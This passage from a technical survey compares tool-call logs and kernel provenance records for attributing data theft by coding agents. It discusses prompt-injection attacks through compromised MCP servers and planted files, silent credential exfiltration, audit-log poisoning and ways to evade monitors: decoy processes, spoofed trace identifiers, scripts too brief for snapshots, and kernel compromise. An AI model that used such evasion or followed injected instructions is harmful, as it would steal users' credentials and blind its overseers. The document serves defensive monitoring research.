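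In a staged example, an agent scheduled a malicious script to run later. The script ran outside both AgentSight's process filter and its time window, but AgentLoupe linked the script's network connection to the agent's earlier work. AgentLoupe's overhead was somewhat higher, between 4.5% and 8.0% on the three timed tasks.

A label may still cover more than one tool call. In the test with the scheduled script, one label covered five exchanges with the model. The label narrows the search to one chain of work, but the investigator needs the other records to find the exchange that produced the script.

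### ExecWeave's grades of evidence

Wong and Chen's ExecWeave takes a more cautious approach to the same gap. It keeps what the agent's software reported in one file and what the operating system showed in another. If a user turns on matching between the two, ExecWeave writes the links it infers to a third file and leaves the originals unchanged, so an investigator who doubts a link can go back to the events behind it.

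ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each finding:

| Grade | Basis | Example from the token leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A system call traced to a process | The script opened the cache file |
| B | A process caught in a periodic snapshot | A snapshot showed the package manager with a connection to the registry |
| C | An event during the session with no established cause | The cache file changed, but the record does not show which process changed it |
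| D | An inference | The tool call probably started this `make` process |
| U | Missing or unclassified support | A claimed upload with no recorded event behind it |

A finding gets the lowest grade of any link it depends on. Suppose the record shows that a process wrote the cache file (grade A), and ExecWeave infers that `make test` started that process (grade D). The claim that the tool call led to the write then gets a D. The grades describe how ExecWeave obtained the evidence, not how harmful the action was. They are not probabilities, and a finding with an A can still be wrong if the record is false.

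### One candidate or no link

To match a command with a process, ExecWeave looks for processes that started soon after the agent requested the command. The search lasts up to three seconds by default, but ends earlier if the log records that the call finished or another command request arrives. A process qualifies if its program name matches or its arguments match exactly.

If *K*(*s*) is the set of qualifying processes for a requested command *s*, the rule is

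φ(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and φ(*s*) = ⊥ otherwise.

The symbol ⊥ means that ExecWeave makes no link. This happens when it finds no candidate or more than one, even if one looks much better than the others. When it makes a link, it attaches a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but the score doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose two sub-agents are working in parallel, one on the login code and one on the payments code. Each asks for `make test`, and a recorder captures everything:

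| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 45.0 | The login agent requests `make test` |
| 45.2 | The payments agent requests `make test` |
| 45.3 | Process 4101 starts for the login agent |
| 45.5 | Process 4102 starts for the payments agent |

For the payments agent's request, the search runs from 45.2 to 48.2 seconds and finds both processes, so *K* = {4101, 4102} and ExecWeave makes no link. A rule that always chose the nearest process would pick 4101, which belongs to the login agent. If a script under 4101 then stole the token, the investigator would wrongly blame the payments agent. ExecWeave makes no link for the login agent's request either, because the search for that request ended at 45.2 seconds, before any process had started.

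If the sub-agents worked in separate directories, a person might still solve this case by comparing the directory in each tool call with the directory of each process. ExecWeave's matching rule does not make this comparison.

Suppose the recorder takes a snapshot of running processes every half second, at 10.0, 10.5 and so on. The login agent requests `make test` at 10.05 seconds, and the payments agent requests `make clean`, which deletes old build files, at 10.10. The `make clean` process runs from 10.15 to 10.17, so no snapshot includes it. The `make test` process starts at 10.20 and appears in the snapshot at 10.5. The log records neither result until after that snapshot, so the search for the `make clean` process is still open when `make test` appears.

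That search now finds exactly one process named `make`, and ExecWeave links it to the payments agent's request. The link is wrong because the process is running `make test` for the login agent. An investigator who checked the process's arguments would notice the mistake here, but not if both agents had requested `make test`.

### The control tests

Wong and Chen tested both situations with artificial event records for which they knew the right answers. When several processes fitted, ExecWeave made no link, as designed, while a version forced to choose the nearest process made false links. When they removed the true process and left one wrong process that also fitted, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one, which they call false uniqueness.

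A much simpler rule, which accepted a process only if it was the sole match for the program's path, did as well as ExecWeave on these tests. The results are therefore stronger evidence for abstaining than for ExecWeave's way of finding candidates. They also don't show how often ExecWeave would abstain in real sessions, where an agent may join several programs in one shell command. ExecWeave makes no link if it cannot extract a single program from the command's text.

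### Short-lived processes and overhead

False uniqueness depends on how many processes the recorder misses. ExecWeave's standard recorder works on Windows, macOS and Linux because it relies on periodic snapshots and not on each system's kernel tracing. Wong and Chen measured its blind spot on Linux by starting child processes at random moments between snapshots, 30 times for each setting:

| Typical lifetime of the process | Time between snapshots | Times recorded |
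| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A script that only copies a token can finish in a few milliseconds. The shortest interval that ExecWeave allows is 20 milliseconds, so such a script's absence from the record is not evidence that it never ran.

Taking the snapshots also slowed the work. Wong and Chen timed the same workloads with and without the recorder, and the median increase was 408.8% for the shortest, 85.2% for the middle one and 62.3% for the longest. The shortest went from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds and the longest from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds, so part of the added time comes from starting and stopping the recorder. Even so, more than 60% is a lot to add to a developer's build time for a record with gaps. These percentages are not directly comparable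 with AgentSight's, because most of its test tasks included time spent waiting for a model.

On Linux, ExecWeave can use `strace` instead, which avoids the gaps between snapshots. That would prevent the second mistake above, but not the ambiguity in the first example.

### When is a guess worth making?

Abstaining has a cost too. If ExecWeave makes no link, an investigator may spend hours on a question that a reasonable guess would have answered in seconds. Suppose a wrong attribution costs *w*, leaving the question open costs *g*, and a guess has probability *p* of being right. Guessing has the lower expected cost only if

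(1 − *p*) × *w* < *g*.

With two equally likely candidates, *p* is 0.5, so a guess makes sense only if a wrong answer is less than twice as bad as no answer. Such a guess might be good enough for a programmer looking for a slow test. It would be a poor basis for disciplining an employee or telling a customer that a particular person's agent stole a password, because people may act on the answer long before anyone discovers the error.

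An investigator trying to stop a leak often doesn't need to know which process caused it. If either sub-agent could have exposed the token, the company can suspend both and cancel every token that either could read. This requires a list of candidates, and ExecWeave does not store every rejected set of candidates in its graph. Somebody could rebuild the list from the original event files, but a better tool would show it directly and explain why each process fits.

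An attacker could also exploit abstention. A malicious script could start several copies of a common program, creating enough candidates to prevent a link. The resulting gap in the graph would accurately reflect the uncertainty but wouldn't be very helpful, though an investigator would have reason to look into the extra copies.

### Passing an identifier to each process

Much of this guessing would be unnecessary if each process carried the identifier of the tool call that started it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that Linux does not automatically link processes to tool calls, so agent software has to pass stable identifiers into tool processes and logs.

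Claude Code's `TRACEPARENT` already does part of this for programs that write their own trace entries. It is an environment variable, a named setting that a process normally passes to its children. A process also passes these variables to the kernel when it calls `execve`, so a kernel recorder that saved `TRACEPARENT` from each `execve` could label a malicious script even if the script wrote no trace entries.

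In the example with the two `make test` commands, processes 4101 and 4102 would then carry different identifiers, and nobody would need a time window to tell them apart. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* recommends giving each child process its own copy of the variables. The recorder should save only the identifier, since other environment variables often contain passwords and tokens.

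By default, Claude Code omits the variable if the user connects to the model through a custom proxy. A program can also delete the variable or replace it with another call's identifier before starting a child process. An attacker could use such a replacement to make the wrong call look responsible. Process descent provides a check, because the child's identifier would then differ from its parent's.

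A build server that stays running between calls keeps the identifier of the call that started it, so work it does for a later call appears to belong to the first one. To fix this, each request to the server would need its own identifier, and the server would have to record it. Wong and Chen list such identifiers as future work and note that agents, tools and the software between them would all have to adopt them.

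### Making each tool call a unit

The kernel can also maintain the boundary between tool calls. AgentCgroup, a prototype by Zheng and colleagues, puts each shell command in its own temporary control group. A small wrapper intercepts the command, creates the group, moves the process into it and removes the group when the command exits. The command's child processes start in the same group, so the kernel has a unit much like the execution units in TRACE, and nobody has to analyse the program beforehand.

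A control group is harder to fake than an environment variable, because a process needs permission to move to another group. But AgentCgroup was designed to share memory and processor time among agents, and was tested by replaying recorded memory use, so its value as evidence is unproven. Each group's name contains a process ID and a time, but for an investigation the wrapper would also have to save the tool call's identifier and keep a record of the group after removing it.

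*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design. It runs each command in a separate sandbox and traces the system calls, so any effect in the trace must come from that command. The trace does not cover work done by background services.

It also matters when software writes its records. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that saves an identifier for each protected operation before sending the operation to the component that carries it out, then attaches the same identifier to the result. If the system crashes in between, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat the operation. An investigator then knows that the operation may have happened, which a log written only after each call would not show. Zhang does not claim that the records are tamper-proof, and an administrator with access to the database can change them.

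With these methods, an investigator could often identify the tool call under which a process ran, but the cause may lie in an earlier call. If an agent writes a script in one call and runs it in the next, the kernel record could connect the two calls through the file. If the agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions in its third call and runs a harmful command in its ninth, the investigator would need the transcript to connect them.

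## Do kernel records reveal data theft that tool-call logs miss?

To establish data theft, an investigator who has linked a script to a tool call still needs evidence that private data went somewhere it should not have gone. The amount of that evidence in a tool-call log depends mainly on whether the agent moved the data itself or a program running inside one of its tools did.

In the invented case, the tool-call log contains only `make test`, and the theft appears only in the kernel record. If the agent had instead opened the token file with a file-reading tool and posted its contents to a website with a shell command, the log would contain both steps.

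King and colleagues print a short example of an agent's transcript beside a system-call log. In the transcript, the agent calls the `Read` tool and gets back the contents of a credentials file. In the log, a process opens a credentials file, reads 412 bytes, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes that begin with a web request to a page called `/exfil`. The transcript excerpt has no entry for the upload.

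Their recorder also kept up to 256 bytes of each text argument, including data that programs wrote. In the token leak, a recorder with this setting would probably have copied the token into its log when the script wrote the cache file. The log would then show that the script had copied the token, which a record of a read followed by a write cannot establish. The company would also have to protect the log, because it would contain the token.

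An agent's written output is a poor guide to whether data has left the system. *Silent Egress* (2026) used observed network traffic as ground truth and found that agents could leak sensitive information through tool calls while checks on their written output missed it. A tool-call log might still have recorded those leaks, because the agent made the calls itself.

### Theft as a path

In a provenance graph, data theft appears as a path from a sensitive file to a connection outside the machine. For the token, the path is

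token file → script → cache file → backup job → storage connection.

An investigator who does not know what an intruder took can list the sensitive files on the machine, trace forward from each one and keep every path that ends at an outside address.

Software can do the same search while events are happening. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces project rules from inside the kernel. When a process reads `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, the system labels the process. If the process then tries to connect to an outside address, a rule can block the connection.

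In a test by its own team, ActPlane detected 77% of 114 recorded rule violations, while three kinds of check that look only at tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The tool-call checks did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was inside a file that the agent ran with a harmless-looking command. Fewer than 1% of the clauses in the wider rule collection concerned the network, so the test is better evidence about hidden actions in general than about data theft.

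Ordinary work can create the same kind of path in the graph as theft, so finding one does not prove theft. A developer's `git push` may read the same token file and send the token to the company's code server, as intended. The graph can show the route and the destination, but not whether anyone permitted the transfer.

### The ACE sessions

King and colleagues, at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. Their collection, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), contains 4,047 sessions, most of them only a few seconds long. In each session, Claude Code, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5, carried out a task in a new container.

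About half the sessions used MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. King and colleagues modified 31 real servers to imitate a compromised package. In the other sessions, any malicious instruction came from a file, a web page, a retrieved document, the agent's saved memory or the user's own prompt. Combining these routes with different goals gave 17 threat models, such as a file that tells the agent to steal credentials. They then sorted the attacks into 12 types by what a recorder could observe.

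The data for each session include the transcript, the list of tools that the servers advertised, and an `strace` log of 15 kinds of system call. The application view contains the transcript and the tool list, which is more than a tool-call log usually holds. The kernel view contains only the `strace` log, and a combined view contains all three records.

To check whether any events landed in the wrong session's log, the team ran three sessions at once, ten times, with scripts that put a different tag in each session's commands, file paths and written data. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag, but only 720 carried any tag, so this search could not have caught an untagged event in the wrong log. A second check matched process IDs to containers and also found no errors.

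Ten detectors then scored the sessions. Two used decision trees, and two were neural networks that other researchers had already trained to work with tables. These four received only numbers, such as how many programs started and how many outside addresses the session contacted. There were 29 from the application view and 57 from the kernel view. Three large language models read the evidence as text and gave a verdict, and three smaller ones did the same after training on ACE sessions. For the kernel view, the language models read a short summary with event counts, the addresses contacted and the names of temporary files.

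### Attacks the detectors had not seen

A detector can do well by learning the quirks of the attacks in its training data. King and colleagues therefore divided the attacks into seven families and tested each family with detectors trained on attacks from only the other six. They also left the harmless sessions that used the same servers or tools out of training. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven tests for one detector of each kind.

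| Detector | Application | Kernel | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained for tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B (language model given examples) | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language model trained on ACE) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

XGBoost with both views scored 0.988 when the training data included the same families and 0.850 when it did not. With the application view alone, the score dropped more, from 0.922 to 0.703.

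Adding kernel evidence to application evidence helped all ten detectors on unfamiliar families, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Adding application evidence to kernel evidence clearly helped only four detectors. It clearly hurt Llama, and the results for the other five were too uncertain to show whether it helped or hurt. King and colleagues suspect that in training Llama learned details of the application text that did not apply to new attacks.

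### Which thefts each view exposed

Scores differ widely between types of attack, which the averages don't show. The next table gives scores for six of the 12 types, averaged over all ten detectors. These scores come from the easier test, in which the detectors had already been given other sessions of the same type.

| Type of attack | Malicious sessions | Application | Kernel | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
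| Silent exfiltration through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Network redirection | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Retrieval manipulation | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Preference manipulation | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent exfiltration, the closest match to the token leak, a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log file, and neither step appears in the transcript. Application-level records were only slightly better than guessing at separating the sessions, while kernel records separated them almost perfectly.

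Tool-call logs and kernel records performed about equally on direct credential reads. In many of these attacks, a file or prompt leads the agent to read the credential with its own tools, so the transcript contains the call. Tool-call logs therefore miss some kinds of theft much more often than others.

Kernel evidence had no real advantage in detecting network redirection, in which data goes to the wrong destination. This is probably because most of the kernel evidence the detectors used consisted of totals, and a connection to the wrong server raises a total as much as a connection to the right one. The median harmless session and the median malicious session both contacted 11 outside addresses. The application score is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.11, because there were only 37 malicious sessions.

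Retrieval manipulation is easier to detect in tool-call logs than in kernel records. The attacker plants text in a document that the agent retrieves to change what the agent writes. The process still reads a document and produces an answer, so its system calls look much like those of a normal run. Preference manipulation, which nudges the agent's choices, was hard to detect from either source alone.

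### How far to trust the scores

King and colleagues labelled the sessions in a way that favours kernel records. They counted a session as malicious only if the attack produced an expected sign, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that sign consisted only of system calls, such as opening a credentials file and then sending data to a planted address. For these attacks, the detectors were partly recovering the pattern used to label the sessions.

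The team dropped 396 sessions in which the agent used the malicious tool or content but the sign did not appear. Counting those sessions as malicious changed the scores by only −0.045 to +0.010. In another check, the team kept only the 239 malicious sessions whose main sign appeared in the application evidence, sometimes alongside a kernel sign. On unfamiliar families, the small trained language models still did better with the kernel view, by a wider margin than before, so the labels probably don't explain the whole result. This result is also a little odd, and may mean that the detectors were picking up side effects of how the team built the attacks.

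Llama's 0.922 also depends on names that a real attacker would not use. When the team replaced most addresses and temporary file names with placeholders in both training and testing, Llama's score fell to 0.759. That figure may be too low, because an unfamiliar address can be good evidence in a real investigation. But the tree and table detectors scored similarly using only numbers, between 0.733 and 0.777, and a figure in that range seems a safer estimate of how well kernel totals can detect a new kind of attack.

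For safety, the team used fake credentials, and attacks that contacted a remote server used addresses reserved for documentation. Only 2.7% of malicious sessions, about 37, triggered a rule for connections to those addresses. Most of the 244 cases counted as silent exfiltration therefore probably ended with the tool writing the credential to a log, without sending it to a remote server. The score of 0.976 is strong evidence that kernel records reveal secrets being collected, but weaker evidence that they reveal secrets being sent out.

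Some classes, such as audit-log poisoning with 11 sessions, are also too small to support firm conclusions. The collection has no successful attacks for three of the threat models, including one in which a web page contained instructions to send data elsewhere, because the agent refused every time. Three other kinds of attack left no usable sign in either record, and the team included them only to show the limits of the method.

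Of the sessions scored, 37% were malicious, far more than a company should expect. On the sessions with altered MCP servers, XGBoost with the combined view caught 92.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless sessions. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, the same rates would give about 41 false alarms for every attack caught. Real coding sessions can also last for hours, so a single theft would change their totals much less than it changes the totals of a nine-second session.

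### Standard rules and a different agent

A kernel monitor running only its default rules would have done little to distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones. King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux, to the ACE logs, leaving out rules that needed data the logs didn't contain. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or malicious. Ranking sessions by how many rules fired gave an AUROC of 0.572 on unfamiliar families.

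Falco's default rules suit servers, where programs rarely start a shell, read a system file such as `/etc/passwd` or create a hidden temporary file. Claude Code does all three in normal use. A company would have to adapt the rules to its agents before the alarms were useful.

A detector adapted to one agent can fail on another. The team recorded another 592 sessions with Mistral's model Devstral 2 in a small harness they wrote, and scored them with detectors adapted using only ACE sessions from the same attack family. The average AUROC was 0.998 for Qwen3-80B, 0.849 for Llama and 0.842 for XGBoost, but it fell to 0.662 for TabPFN. The team traced TabPFN's failure to a single feature, the count of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, but the new harness created none in 57% of sessions.

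For credential theft the results were worse:

| Detector | View | All five families | Credential theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | Combined | 0.842 | 0.718 |
| TabPFN | Combined | 0.662 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-80B | Combined | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 |

Llama, the only one of the four that relied on kernel evidence alone, did little better than guessing on credential theft. Qwen3-80B did extremely well, but the new collection has only 13 malicious scenarios, which the team repeated many times. An organisation that changes its agent or harness should expect to retest its detector.

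### From a bad session to a stolen file

Each detector scores a whole session. From the score, an investigator might learn that the session containing `make test` deserves attention, but not which file a program read or where the contents went. None of the ten detectors used a provenance graph, and totals cannot replace one, because a session with one read of a token and one upload has the same totals whichever came first.

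The order of events mattered little for detection. King and colleagues also trained four neural networks on the full stream of system calls, and two of the networks used the order of the calls. All four scored between 0.517 and 0.578 on unfamiliar families, while a similar network given only summary totals scored 0.836. Order is essential for reconstruction, however, and was needed to rule out the package registry as a recipient of the token.

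The raw ACE logs contain paths, addresses and times, so someone could build provenance graphs from them. The graphs would have gaps, because the logs record only 15 system calls and omit some that a full provenance recorder needs, including the one that renames a file. Each log also covers only its own container, so the upload in the token leak would be missing.

ACE therefore supports using kernel evidence to choose which sessions to investigate. It does not measure how often an investigator with a provenance graph would correctly identify what data left the machine. Measuring this would require a test with known answers for each file and destination.

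### Encrypted content and permitted destinations

Even a complete path usually ends at an encrypted connection, where the kernel records the address, time and amount of data but not the readable content. The amount is weak evidence because a program can compress the data or mix it with other data.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem for the agent's own conversation because AgentSight copies it before it is encrypted. A company might set this up for the few agents it uses, but it could hardly do so for every script in every package.

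Permitted destinations are difficult for a different reason. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test. Argus, the paper's defence system, lets the agent work in the project directory and download packages from an approved registry. A malicious instruction then makes one process read a cloud credential and pass it to another, which tries to contact an unknown server. Argus can stop this because it has tracked the credential between the processes and the server is not on any list of permitted destinations.

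The destination address does not reveal theft when the data goes to an approved server. Argus therefore stops relying on the approved list once a process has touched sensitive data, and uses a separate language model to check whether the connection fits the user's request. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the model's judgement about purpose rather than on a fact about the machine. The check also affects harmless work, because an agent that has read a secret may later need to download a package.

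Tests of Argus show that theft is much harder to recognise when it resembles the task. In three groups of attacks with distinctive system activity, including credential theft, at least 73% of attacks failed with every model tested. In three other groups, the attacks used the same file reads, searches and web requests as normal work, and only 20% to 47% failed with three of the four models. Argus has to decide within moments, while an investigator can take days and interview the user, but both start from the same ambiguous events. When data goes to an approved service, the kernel record generally identifies the server but not the customer account that received the data.

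### Traffic to the model provider

A harness like Codex sends the conversation so far, including any tool output, to an outside company with each request to a cloud model. If a tool has printed a file, the provenance graph contains a path from that file to an outside connection, just as it would if someone had stolen the file.

The token can also leave by this path repeatedly. Suppose a session makes 100 requests to the model and the agent prints the token just after the 40th. The next 60 requests would all contain the token, unless the harness shortened the conversation. In the backup example, a forward trace linked 161 uploads to the token and nearly all of those links were false, but these 60 requests would be real transfers of the token to another company.

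Whether data sent to the model provider counts as exfiltration depends on what the company has allowed. For example, its contract may allow sending source code but forbid sending passwords. If investigators include all traffic to the provider, they will find a path from nearly every file the agent has read. Ignoring that traffic leaves them far fewer paths to examine, but they will miss a breach of the contract.

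Other connections also become harder to interpret, because every command the harness starts after receiving the token lies on a path from the token file. Argus would likewise mark all of these commands. The tool-call arguments can often show whether a particular command contained the token, if the log kept them in full.

Developers can limit what reaches the provider. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats the cloud model as untrusted. If the agent's code prints text from a protected file, the model receives a placeholder and the user's terminal shows the real contents. A coarse kernel graph would still contain a path from the file to the provider, because the process read the file before it sent the placeholder.

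The token leak would have a similar false path if the script had printed "done" after reading the token, but the transcript would show that the script had added only that word to the conversation.

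## How complete and accurate are kernel records?

In the token leak, an investigator could rule out the package registry as a recipient only if the kernel record was complete and in the right order. Sekar and colleagues defend coarse tracking on the grounds that it misses no effect of an attack, but this also requires a complete log. Real logs often don't meet this requirement.

### Missing names and false paths

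In *Minding the Gap*, a workshop paper from February 2026, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar looked for errors in the data that TRACE produced in the last DARPA engagement. They chose TRACE because its data were the most complete they had seen from the programme.

| Problem | Number found | Effect on a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files with no identifying record | 158,850 | A process used a file, but nobody can tell which one |
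| Processes with no identifying record | about 11,600 | The trace reaches a process whose program is unknown |
| Files and pipes with no recorded use | 2,851,321 | Any path through them is missing |
| Pipes with only reads or only writes | 87,313 | Data enters and never leaves, or the reverse |

More than 75% of the files in the data, counting pipes as files, had no recorded use, and about 90% of those were pipes.

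Many files and processes are unknown because recording began too late. A `read` call identifies its file only by a descriptor number, so a recorder that missed the earlier `openat` doesn't have the file's name. If the recorder on the developer's machine had started after the harness, a backward trace from the upload could end at a process number, with nothing to show that the process was an agent.

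Pipes went missing because TRACE named their ends by descriptor numbers, which programs often change. If the software loses track of one change, the two ends of a pipe get different names and the recorded path breaks. When an agent's harness collects a command's output through a pipe, such a break would hide the route from a secret file to the model provider.

The data also contained paths that never existed. A terminal's screen output and keyboard input are separate, but the record used one name for both. If one user's program writes to terminal 4, and a program run by a later user assigned the same terminal number reads from it, the graph shows information passing from the first user to the second. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through devices like this. They are a small share of the trillions of paths in the graph, but any of them could lead an investigator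 to the wrong person.

Events can also appear in the wrong order, because each processor core has its own clock and the clocks can differ by a hundred nanoseconds or more. Kimm and colleagues found many processes that seemed to act after they had ended, but could not count all such errors in the DARPA data. An error this small could reverse two nearly simultaneous events on different cores, but it would not affect the token leak, where the script contacted the registry a second before it read the token.

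### Repairing the record

Kimm and colleagues built a recorder called Improv to fix these problems. It identifies each file, pipe and connection by its kernel object, so it can still identify them if a descriptor number changes. It numbers events from a single counter shared by all cores, and it gives a terminal's input and output separate names. When a name is missing, Improv looks it up in `/proc`, where Linux provides details of running processes.

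The table compares Improv with eAudit, the recorder that Improv extends. The number before each arrow is how many problems eAudit left, and the number after it is how many Improv left.

| Workload | Unidentified processes | Unidentified files, pipes and connections | Events out of order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic file and process operations | 75 of 190 → 0 | 91 of 2,561 → 0 | 1,560 of 52,000 → 0 |
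| Listing files | 70 of 109 → 0 | about 4,500 of 376,000 → 5 | 1.4 million of 34 million → 0 |
| Web server | 56 of 90 → 0 | 30 of 2,209 → 0 | 412,000 of 20.6 million → 0 |
| Database | 56 of 91 → 0 | 229 of 2,821 → 0 | 405,000 of 8.1 million → 0 |

The repairs added little overhead. The recorder's processor time rose from 3.1% to 5.5% of the workload's own, and the workloads' slowdown rose from 16.6% to 17.4%.

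These results show that most gaps are avoidable, but not how much closing them would improve an investigation. Kimm and colleagues counted the identities Improv recovered, but they did not test whether anyone could reconstruct an attack more accurately, and they did not report how many false terminal paths it removed. Improv must make its lookups while the process or file still exists, so it cannot repair old logs.

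### When the recorder cannot keep up

A recorder that receives events faster than it can store them has to delay the programs it monitors or discard some events. Sekar and colleagues measured both effects with a simulated mail server and a script that repeatedly started a small program. The standard Linux audit daemon, which stores the audit subsystem's records, avoided losing events by slowing the tests five- to eightfold. On the mail server test, CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF, a recorder designed for containers, lost about 98%. CamFlow captured everything only after the researchers slowed the tests roughly tenfold.

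Sekar and colleagues designed eAudit to avoid this choice, mainly by handling events in batches. On their 12-core machine, putting a record in the queue that leads out of the kernel took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that writes the log took about 2.9. Doing both for every event costs 3.7 microseconds, which limits the recorder to about 270,000 events per second. By default, eAudit collects 100 events before using the queue and wakes the logging program once every eight batches, so the cost per event falls to

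0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / 800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds.

It also writes much shorter records, averaging 17 bytes on the mail server test compared with 850 for the audit daemon.

eAudit lost no events in any of seven tests, one of which made about 17 million system calls per second. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, lost more than 95% in its worst case. eAudit slowed the tests by about 18% on average, or 5.8% without the three that Sekar and colleagues had designed to push the machine to its limit. Agent-Warden's overhead of at most 3.5% and the increases of over 60% from ExecWeave's snapshots come from different workloads, so they are only a rough guide to which recorder is cheaper.

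An outside team has since confirmed the main result. In August 2026 Houssel and colleagues rated ways of capturing kernel events on five criteria. eBPF did well on three: it slows the machine little, can record a lot, and is unlikely to crash it. Its ratings on the other two, compatibility across kernel versions and resistance to interference, depended on where in the kernel the recorder attached.

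The team then ran five open-source provenance systems on tasks with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process starts, and calculated

loss = (1 − events recorded / events expected) × 100%.

eAudit again lost nothing. The four systems that build provenance graphs, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, lost between 90% and 100% in most tests. eAudit has an easier job, because it saves a plain stream of system calls and leaves somebody else to build the graph later.

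SPADE lost 91% to 99% of events, even though it gets them from the audit daemon, which lost none in the earlier result. Different settings probably explain much of the gap. Sekar and colleagues tried every available performance setting, while Houssel and colleagues kept the defaults, which may have let the software discard events instead of making programs wait. SPADE also does extra work to turn the events into a graph.

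Both teams used tests far more intense than most agent sessions. The agent sessions that King and colleagues recorded averaged about 3,500 events. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to a coding agent's heavier work. In that test, sysdig recorded nearly every event, but two other monitoring tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost a significant share. A build like the one in the token leak would therefore not necessarily cause a recorder to lose many events, but a company should test its recorder on its own builds.

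Lost events weaken some conclusions more than others. A recorded upload is good evidence that data left the machine, even if thousands of other events are missing. But if the log contains no upload, an investigator can't conclude that the data stayed on the machine without knowing how many events the recorder dropped. Even a log with no losses covers only the calls that the recorder's designers chose to record. Houssel and colleagues found that none of the teams behind the system-call recorders had checked whether the calls they recorded were enough to build a complete provenance graph.

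### Containers that share a kernel

A server may run many agents in separate containers that share one kernel. A recorder in that kernel can receive events from every container, so it needs a way to identify which container each event came from. The audit daemon does not record this, so other software has to work it out. File paths can also be ambiguous, because the same path can refer to different files in different containers.

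Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of recording one container while an identical one ran beside it. The table shows the processor time added by a recorder attached to the kernel's security hooks.

| Where the software discards the other container's events | Starting processes | Network connections | Writing files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the recording program runs | 0.45% | 0.69% | 7.89% |
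| Inside the recording program | 0.85% | 0.85% | 8.55% |
| After the events leave the kernel | 1.66% | 1.65% | 9.55% |

The method with the lowest overhead attaches the recorder directly to the container's control group. It needs Linux 6.0 or later and works only for eBPF programs on security hooks.

Early filtering can discard events before an investigator knows they matter, as it would with the backup job's events in the token leak. Filtering last uses more resources and doubled the number of records in this test, but it keeps the other events available if the investigation widens. Filtering by process ID can lose even more. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a monitor attached to a single process may miss events from other processes that process starts, which would include the package's script.

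### If the kernel is not sound

All these recorders rely on the kernel to report events correctly. For Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads the recorder are trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for many agent sessions, since a script running under an ordinary user account normally cannot alter the kernel. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel-level monitoring as the hardest of its designs to bypass. The assumption is much less reasonable if the agent has administrator rights.

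Kimm and colleagues point out that if an attacker controls the kernel, no log made on that machine can be trusted. Improv would not help, because it gets its missing details from the same kernel. A consistent graph would not be reassuring either, since the attacker could have made the false entries fit together.

An investigator then needs to estimate the earliest time the attacker could have gained control. Records that reached a protected server before that time are still usable. The attacker may have altered any records that stayed on the machine, however old they are, and records made after that time may be false even if they are now on another server. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the storage server's own log, becomes much more valuable. If too little of the record survives, the company has to assume that every password and token on the machine was stolen, and cancel them all.

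An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to destroy recent records that have not yet left the machine. Sekar and colleagues found that under heavy load, eAudit left only several hundred to about a thousand events exposed to this risk. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* later found that under light load, eAudit's records could remain exposed for several seconds. The light-load finding is more relevant to many agents, because a machine may do very little while the harness waits for the model.

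Mishra and Sekar's improved version, WinSeal, sends records to a locked-down server and keeps the delay below 10 milliseconds. It slowed their demanding tests by a total of 9.5%. A laptop that is often offline has to store its records locally, where tamper-evident storage can reveal that records were deleted but cannot restore them.

### Outside the machine

The developer's kernel record ends when the backup job sends the token to the storage server. It cannot show whether an outsider then downloaded the file, or whether anyone used the token on the company's code server. The investigator needs the access logs from both servers, and should ask for them quickly in case the servers' owners delete old entries.

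Actions in remote services leave equally little evidence on the host. If an agent deletes a cloud database, the deletion happens on the provider's machines, and the host's kernel record shows an exchange of encrypted data with the provider. According to the *AARM* specification, email and database queries also appear in the kernel only as calls such as `connect` and `write`.

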